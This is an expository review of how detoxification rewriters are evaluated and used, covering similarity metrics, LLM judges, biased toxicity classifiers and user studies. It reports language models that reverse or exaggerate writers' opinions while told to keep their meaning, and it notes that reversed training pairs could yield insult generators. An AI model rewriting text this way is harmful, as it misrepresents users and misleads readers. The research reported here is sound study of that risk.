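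### Why ordinary tests flatter similarity measures

Pauli and colleagues found it puzzling that, in earlier research, similarity measures often correlate reasonably well with human ratings of content, even though these measures can't distinguish a change in style from an error in content.

A system's outputs may tend to be good or bad in every respect at once. In one set of ratings of simplified sentences, fluency correlated with content at 0.763, and style with content at 0.709. On such data, a metric that detected only clumsy writing would seem to measure content fairly well, but it would miss the error in a fluent rewrite that reverses the writer's opinion.

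To separate these effects, Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites for six tasks, including detoxification. They made two versions of each source sentence. One changed the style a lot but kept the content, and the other stayed close to the original wording but had an error in its content. They introduced the errors by swapping key information, leaving it out or making something up. On this test set, many similarity measures did not correlate with human ratings.

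The test is deliberately difficult, and real systems produce more varied outputs. But detoxification systems do make the error it focuses on. CondBERT, for example, changed "selfish" to "misunderstood" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content metric has to know which change of style the user asked for. Their own method gives a language model the source sentence with three different instructions: rewrite it in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each token of the output, the method takes the highest of the three probabilities, and then it averages the logarithms:

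C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat).

If the instruction is to make the library comment civil, "person" is a plausible replacement for "idiot". Its highest probability might be 0.30, which contributes log 0.30, or −1.2, to the score. "Expert" is unlikely under all three instructions. If its highest probability is, say, 0.01, it contributes −4.6 and lowers the score much more. Embedding similarity doesn't use the instruction, so the instruction can't raise its score for "person" relative to "expert".

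### Language models as judges

A large language model can be told to ignore the expected change in tone, so it should judge rewrites better than a similarity formula does. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and several BART models. The table shows how metrics that need no reference text rank-correlate with human ratings for detoxification.

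| Criterion | Metric | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | classifier's yes-or-no verdict | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Style | GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Style | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Content | BLEU | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Content | embedding similarity | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Content | GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Content | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.16 |

GPT-4 was about twice as good as the classifier at judging style. At judging content, it was better than embedding similarity in English, though still poor, and slightly worse in Hindi. Llama 3.1 8B did badly at everything, so we can't infer much about one LLM judge from another's results.

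Mukherjee and colleagues also combined several metrics, fitting the weights to the same human ratings they used for testing. This should make the combination look better than it is, but its agreement with the ratings for English content was still only 0.19.

The pattern was similar in the nine-language study. On toxicity, GPT-4.1 mini agreed well with human judgement in every language, and the new classifier-based score beat all the LLM judges only in Chinese. On content, the embedding measure that uses both the original and the reference beat the untrained judges in six of the nine languages.

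Training on human ratings makes a small model a much better judge. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B was the best judge of toxicity in five languages and the best or nearly the best judge of content in seven. Protasov and colleagues trained the model on rewrites by 14 systems and tested it on rewrites by the other six. But all 20 systems had rewritten the same toxic sentences, so the model had already learned from human ratings of other rewrites of the test sentences. This made the test easier, and the model may do less well on new sentences.

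Results on two Russian datasets conflict, so findings from one dataset may not generalise to another. On the Russian sentences from PAN 2024, nearly all the LLM judges agreed with human judgement of toxicity better than the classifier-based score did. On an older dataset, with rewrites of 875 sentences by 15 systems, the classifier-based score did better than both LLM judges tested. Protasov and colleagues call the contradiction surprising but don't explain it.

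### Why fluency is hard to judge

Dementieva and colleagues found that none of the untrained language models they tried as judges of fluency for PAN 2025 reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings. The ratings themselves are part of the problem, because 92% of the training examples had a positive label for fluency. The organisers' own trained models labelled everything fluent, which is usually correct but doesn't help identify bad rewrites.

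Skewed labels also lower the correlations of better metrics. Suppose a metric gives every rewrite a different score and ranks all the fluent ones above all the others. If a share p of the rewrites is labelled fluent, the metric's rank correlation with the labels is √(3p(1 − p)). This is 0.87 when half the rewrites are labelled fluent, but only 0.47 when 92% are. A correlation of 0.3 for a metric such as XCOMET is therefore not as weak as it looks. Skewed labels are less of an excuse for a low correlation from an LLM judge that answers only yes or no, because its answers could in principle match the labels exactly.

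The human labels and the judges' instructions may also define fluency differently. The labels in the PAN 2025 training data record whether a rewrite is at least as fluent as the toxic original. The prompt that Protasov and colleagues print has the model judge whether a single text is natural, without seeing the original. People would therefore give a faithful rewrite of a garbled post a positive label, but the model would judge it unnatural. If the PAN organisers used a similar prompt, some of the apparent errors come only from this difference in definition.

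In the PAN 2025 results, systems ranked above the human references. LLM judges scored toxicity, which they assess fairly reliably, and meaning, which they assess less reliably, while XCOMET-lite scored fluency. The ranking justifies a blind test comparing the best systems with human rewrites, but it is not a substitute for that test.

### The classifier as a measuring instrument

Many studies use toxicity classifiers at several stages. Laugier and colleagues, for example, graded rewrites with the same classifier that had sorted their training data. Dale and colleagues used separate classifiers to choose and grade rewrites, but they filled their test set with the sentences that one of their classifiers scored as most toxic. Insults that this classifier missed were unlikely to get into the test set, so systems were unlikely to lose marks for leaving them in. The PAN 2025 organisers trained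 the grading classifier on samples from many of the collections that had supplied the toxic sentences.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Google's Perspective and describes the same circularity. Some projects used Perspective both to label the training data and to evaluate the models trained on it. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes scores well on such a test, because the test contains the same mistakes.

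Some of Perspective's mistakes follow a pattern. Early tests by its developers found that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found too many false alarms for African-American English, for posts about LGBTQ people and for slurs that a group has reclaimed. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues say that outsiders cannot trace the causes, because Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, did not document who labelled the data or how.

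Classifier errors can reward bad rewrites. If a classifier treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a system can raise its style accuracy by deleting the word, even though it is part of the content. A classifier can also miss toxicity, so that a Hindi insult with a score of 0.10 would count as a successful rewrite even if the system left it unchanged.

Perspective also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. Scores for two detoxification systems graded in different years may reflect different standards, even if both papers name the same tool.

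Perspective closes at the end of 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company stopped handling requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. The closure also affects PAN, whose organisers used Perspective scores to choose many of the French and Italian test sentences. Those sentences remain available, but nobody will be able to repeat the selection or extend it in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare a new classifier with the old one but not grade new rewrites.

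Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, will stay available but has similar weaknesses. It was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### Language models and the word "you"

A language model used in place of the classifier has its own biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026) compared language models' judgements with human raters' on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

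The table shows how often Haiku flagged comments that most raters had called non-toxic. The last column gives the figures for a single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters.

| Second-person words in the comment | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by one human rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| Four or more | 50.9% | 10.0% |

Comments that address somebody might also be ruder in ways that most raters overlooked. To test this, the researchers replaced "you" with third-person words and changed nothing else. Among clearly non-toxic replies deep in a discussion, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the pronoun itself causes part of the effect. All seven language models in the study had the same bias. Even when the researchers made each model flag as many comments as the human raters did, the models flagged non-toxic comments with at least four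 forms of "you" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Detoxify's ratio was only slightly lower, at 3.2.

Haiku's toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, agreed with human raters better overall than those of Google's Gemma, but wrongly rose as replies got deeper into a discussion. The human ratings fell slightly with depth, and Gemma's also fell. Deeper replies say "you" more often, and Haiku's errors were associated with that word.

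The study did not test rewriting systems, but the bias could easily affect them. "You are wrong about the library" and "That is wrong about the library" are about equally civil. A judge with this bias would tend to favour a system that writes the second, and a system trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to avoid addressing anyone. Judges that compare a rewrite with its original, as at PAN 2025, may be less affected when both texts contain "you". When only the original contains it, the judge could score the removal of the pronoun as if it were the removal of an insult.

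### What a sound evaluation should report

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else classifiers that anyone can download, with a fixed version. They also want researchers to publish the settings and instructions of any LLM judge. Together with the other findings, this suggests that a paper on a rewriting system should report:

- separate scores for style, content and fluency, along with the joint score;
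- the same scores for an unchanged copy of the input and for human rewrites;
- the exact version, training data and cut-off of each classifier, and whether it also helped to select the data or the rewrites;
- human ratings of a random sample, with the questions asked and the agreement among raters;
- the metric's correlation with those ratings in each language, and how evenly the ratings are spread;
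- a count of reversed opinions, which similarity measures tend to miss;
- how the style score changes when only a pronoun or the name of a group changes.

Publishing the rewrites themselves also lets others grade them again when a tool changes or closes.

Human ratings of a sample can also correct the automatic score. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 90% of a system's 10,000 rewrites as neutral. On a random sample of 500, the judge accepts 91% and human raters accept 82%. The judge's rate is nine percentage points too high on the sample, and subtracting that from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 81% for all 10,000. This works even if the judge is biased, as long as the sample is random and the raters apply the study's definition of neutral text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses a refined version of this method to measure trends in online discussions.

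## What happens when people are offered rewrites

Human raters can approve of a rewrite that its intended user ignores, resents or accepts without reading. How much harm a bad rewrite does depends on who controls the change. A program can suggest milder wording to writers before they post, soften a post on one reader's screen, or show moderators a less abusive version of the posts they review. A platform can also alter posts without telling anyone.

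| Use | Who decides | If the insult survives | If the meaning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion before posting | the writer | the writer has wasted a few seconds | the writer may notice, or may publish an opinion they don't hold |
| Softened view | the reader | the reader sees abuse they asked not to see | the reader answers something nobody wrote, or misses a threat |
| Milder text for moderation | the moderator | the moderator reads some abuse after all | a hateful post may stay up, or a harmless one may come down |
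| Silent change | the platform | the post still offends | the writer appears to hold an opinion they never expressed, and may not find out |

*DeMod* (2024) describes a tool that uses ChatGPT to flag toxic wording in a writer's draft, explain the problem and propose a change. Dale and colleagues also suggest rewriting a chatbot's answers before a user sees them, which raises fewer objections because it doesn't change a person's words.

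### Effects on wording

Some people tone down a message if a program merely asks them to think again. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested such a prompt on Twitter, their employer at the time. The six-week experiment covered 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply in English. Half of them saw a prompt before the reply went out. It displayed the draft and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway, but did not offer a rewrite.

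Users sent 69% of the replies that triggered a prompt unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, the researchers judged 37 less offensive than the draft, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. About 8% of prompts therefore led to a less offensive reply.

Users who got prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not fall. The classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so any disguised insult it missed registered as an improvement.

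People seem more willing to accept a finished rewrite, although the best evidence comes from a different setting. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans through a survey firm and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some chats, one partner got help from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. At every other turn, the program held back that person's first message of more than four words and offered three alternatives. One restated the other partner's point, one acknowledged that the other partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

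The paper reports that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. However, its analysis of wording, which covers every original message that a suggestion replaced, includes only 899 messages. This is exactly half of 1,798, so the true acceptance rate is unclear. The accepted versions contained more agreement, hedging and positive emotion than the originals.

Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the suggestions changed the subject, and found the same mix of topics before and after. This test cannot detect a reversed opinion, since "background checks save lives" and "background checks save nobody" are about the same topic. Two of the three kinds of suggestion add something the writer had not said, which may help a conversation but would count as an error in detoxification.

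*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of nudging people to acknowledge the limits of their own knowledge, rather than to be more polite. The nudges increased intellectual humility on several contentious topics without reducing the number of posts. The intervention and its evaluation relied on the same GPT-4.1 classifier, so part of the gain may reflect wording that the classifier scores highly rather than greater humility.

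### Effects on the conversation

People may also respond less offensively to milder messages. On Twitter, 2.9% of the replies to prompted users' flagged tweets were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group. The prompts also had some effect on what users wrote later. In the group that saw them, 8,232 people drafted at least five offensive replies during the experiment, 13% fewer than the 9,450 in the control group. But the prompts became less effective with repetition, with users cancelling 11% of their replies the first time they saw one and a smaller share after that.

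In the gun-law chats, partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, mainly on how understood and respected they felt. The people who received the suggestions did not rate it higher. This fits the program's purpose, which was to make the other person feel heard.

AI help does not always make a discussion friendlier. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four kinds of assistance in a simulated chat room, including suggested replies and feedback on draft comments. With all four, participants gave one another more "dislikes", although suggested replies also drew more "love" reactions. Participants given suggested replies or an AI assistant to chat with said such help would make them more willing to join online discussions.

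### Effects on attitudes

Argyle and colleagues measured respect for political opponents separately from opinions about guns. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion became about 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to opponents in general. The gain was about 6 points in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants had a chat that long. The suggestions did not change views on gun laws more than an ordinary chat did. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

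The closest comparisons for effects on readers come from trials that hid or reordered posts without rewording them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering made offensive content less visible but did not change how users behaved. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of reordering social media feeds. Together, they reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. One version, which moved nuanced and compassionate posts up and toxic ones down, reduced it by 0.042. The trial found no significant change in empathy or support for partisan violence.

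If showing people less abuse has such small effects, softening it may not do much more. Softening a post differs from hiding it because the reader still sees the opponent's argument, which could increase understanding or expose the reader to more views they dislike.

Polite wording also doesn't reliably show what people think. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares Reddit comments from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Hostility and toxicity fell modestly, while ideological divisions may have deepened. According to the paper, text alone cannot show whether users became less hostile. People may have let a chatbot polish their comments, or the most hostile users may have posted less.

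### Milder text for moderators

Moderators have to read abuse to do their job. A milder version might protect them, but it might also hide what they are supposed to judge. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 80 people in South Korea, only 11 of whom had worked as moderators. Each person judged 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw the original comments, and another saw them with the targets of the abuse hidden. A third saw the comments with the offensive expressions paraphrased by a language model. The fourth saw comments with both changes but could click to see the original words. In the table, a higher mood score is better, a higher fatigue score is worse, and recall is the share of hateful comments that participants caught.

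| Version of the comments | Mood, before and after | Fatigue, before and after | Perceived severity | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0, 2.0 | 2.6, 9.1 | 3.94 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Targets hidden | 10.7, 2.7 | 2.3, 6.2 | 3.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Offence paraphrased | 10.4, 0.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 3.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.4, −0.3 | 3.8, 10.5 | 3.58 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

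Everybody felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no statistically significant differences in mood or fatigue between the groups. Yet 75% of participants agreed that paraphrasing had protected their well-being. Some described it as a buffer that gave them time to prepare or kept them from absorbing the commenters' prejudices. One session may be too short to show such benefits, which would matter most to someone who reads abuse every day.

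Accuracy did not fall. Recall was highest in the group with both protections, but this may be due to chance because individuals varied widely. In the group that saw the originals, one person caught 5% of the hateful comments and another caught 98%. The lower severity ratings are a clearer cause for concern. If a site bases penalties on how severe a comment seems, softened text could lead moderators to punish abuse too lightly.

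### Edits that change an opinion

A writer who accepts a suggested rewrite may end up publishing a different opinion. Early detoxifiers sometimes reversed a comment's meaning, and current language models can do so even when nobody has asked them to make a text more polite. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues measured this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) by giving nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Eight were open models from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen and GPT families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

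The models had to turn an argument into a post, or to improve an existing post, polish it or make it more engaging. They were always instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each original and rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

In the main analysis, the researchers counted only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original, since a user would probably reject the others. Even among these, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, shifted posts significantly on all six topics in the set of existing posts. It moved them against atheism and in favour of feminism, legal abortion, concern about climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry feminist post that scored 0.70 into a proud declaration that scored 0.97.

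The researchers also counted how often a post changed sides altogether.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Concern about climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
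| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The newer commercial model reversed the stance of posts far less often, but its reversals were still lopsided on feminism and climate change. Some reversals look like misunderstandings. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote the post as if the alarm were sincere and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction". Another writer asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen removed the contempt by reversing the opinion, turning the question into praise for "the power of experience".

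The exact percentages are uncertain because nobody checked the rewrites. The classifiers correctly classified 87% of human-written posts on these topics and 82% of those on feminism. They may also count a cheerful, polished tone as support. However, when the researchers gave Gemma a conservative viewpoint in its instructions, its shift in favour of abortion weakened or reversed, so the scores reflect opinion and not just tone. The study did not test detoxification. A request to remove insults might produce fewer reversals because it is narrower, or it might produce more because so many insults express disagreement.

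### How a small shift could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues then estimated what such edits could do to opinion across a social network. In their model, people repeatedly average their own starting opinion with the opinions they see:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, λᵢ is their stubbornness, and Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i. The function f represents the AI, which changes the opinion in each post before others read it. In the simplest case, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, so every edit pulls a post slightly towards the AI's neutral point, ν.

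Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, ν is 0.80 and m is 0.90. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04. People who read the edited posts then shift a little themselves, and the AI edits their next posts too. If everyone is equally stubborn and gives as much influence as they receive, the final shift is the first one multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

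With λ = 0.3, this factor is 0.7 / 0.37 = 1.9, so the average opinion ends up about 0.076 higher, at 0.476.

For a more realistic estimate, the researchers derived f from Gemma's actual edits and simulated a real network of 81,306 Twitter accounts, assuming that 60% of users always let the AI edit their posts. On abortion, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of editing, the largest ratio across many settings. The simulation assumed that readers accept every edited post as the user's real opinion, and the researchers did not observe opinion changes in real users.

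Experiments with readers suggest that AI rewriting can shift readers' opinions, but only slightly for any single text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the paragraph, the writer's notes or just a rating of how much the writer agreed with the proposal. Among 7,996 readers in a follow-up, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and not significant when it had changed it only a little. A rewriter that stays close to the original may therefore have little extra effect on readers' opinions.

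### Consent and censorship

Dale and colleagues defend detoxification as milder than what platforms already do. Sites automatically delete offensive messages, along with any point the writer was making, while a suggested rewrite leaves the choice to the writer. The Twitter experiment supports part of this defence, because prompted users sent fewer offensive replies without writing fewer replies overall.

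The strongest objection to offering rewrites, even optional ones, is one D'Alonzo and colleagues cite: civility can hold back justified anger, so that people put up with unjust arrangements instead of changing them. It can also lead people to avoid difficult subjects such as racism. A button that always offers a calmer version favours those who are content with how things are. Toxicity classifiers also too often flag harmless posts that are written in African-American English or mention gay people, so some writers would have to defend their wording much more often than others.

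The measured loss of anger is fairly small. Röttger and colleagues found that readers rated writers who had AI assistance 3.7 points lower on anger and 9.6 points higher on optimism, on a 100-point scale. The texts were political paragraphs, not insults, so a tool that targets rude messages could remove more anger.

The evidence that AI assistance standardises speech is stronger. On 22 of 29 measures, AI-assisted writers came across as more alike than they did in their own words. They also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. Some writers would welcome that, but it is unclear how much they gain. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) finds that a writing tool on Change.org changed the petitions but not their outcomes.

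Leaving the choice to writers also gives them only limited protection against rewrites that distort their views. Writers in the British study could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, although it made them seem more extreme, which most of them said they did not want. In a follow-up with another 669 writers, warning some of them about such distortions made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

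About half of the writers who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph had. They may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer writing, rather than missed it through carelessness.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions and choosing the one with the least predicted distortion reduced it by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%. A company that wants people to use its tool therefore has little reason to choose the more faithful version.

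Changing text without telling the writer removes even this weak check, and Dale and colleagues reject the practice. The platform's instructions to the model can also bias the output. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Across 78 posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported the writer's position 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion. Most of this gap came from an instruction to offer insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

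According to the same paper, European Union law probably does not prohibit such shifts in users' opinions, and most platforms would not have to label text that an AI has edited. LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts with AI for more than two years before it dropped the feature in 2026.

### Making text more toxic

The same techniques could turn neutral text into abuse. Dale and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect CondBERT, their word-replacing system, to be bad at it. Toxic sentences usually contain recognisable offensive words, many of which have neutral synonyms. A neutral sentence such as "Closing the library on Saturdays is a bad decision" has no obvious place for an insult, and few of its words have abusive synonyms. The researchers think the results would probably be no better than those of simple handwritten rules for inserting rude words.

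This argument is less convincing for ParaGeDi, their paraphrasing system. Its style model already predicts both toxic and neutral wording, so a user could swap the two labels to make the paraphraser produce toxic text. Other systems are even easier to misuse. CAE-T5 learned to write toxic versions of civil comments as part of its training, and anyone can reverse published pairs of toxic and neutral sentences to train a model that adds insults. The machine-written insults that Pletenev and colleagues collected were repetitive, but repetitive insults can still be used to harass people.
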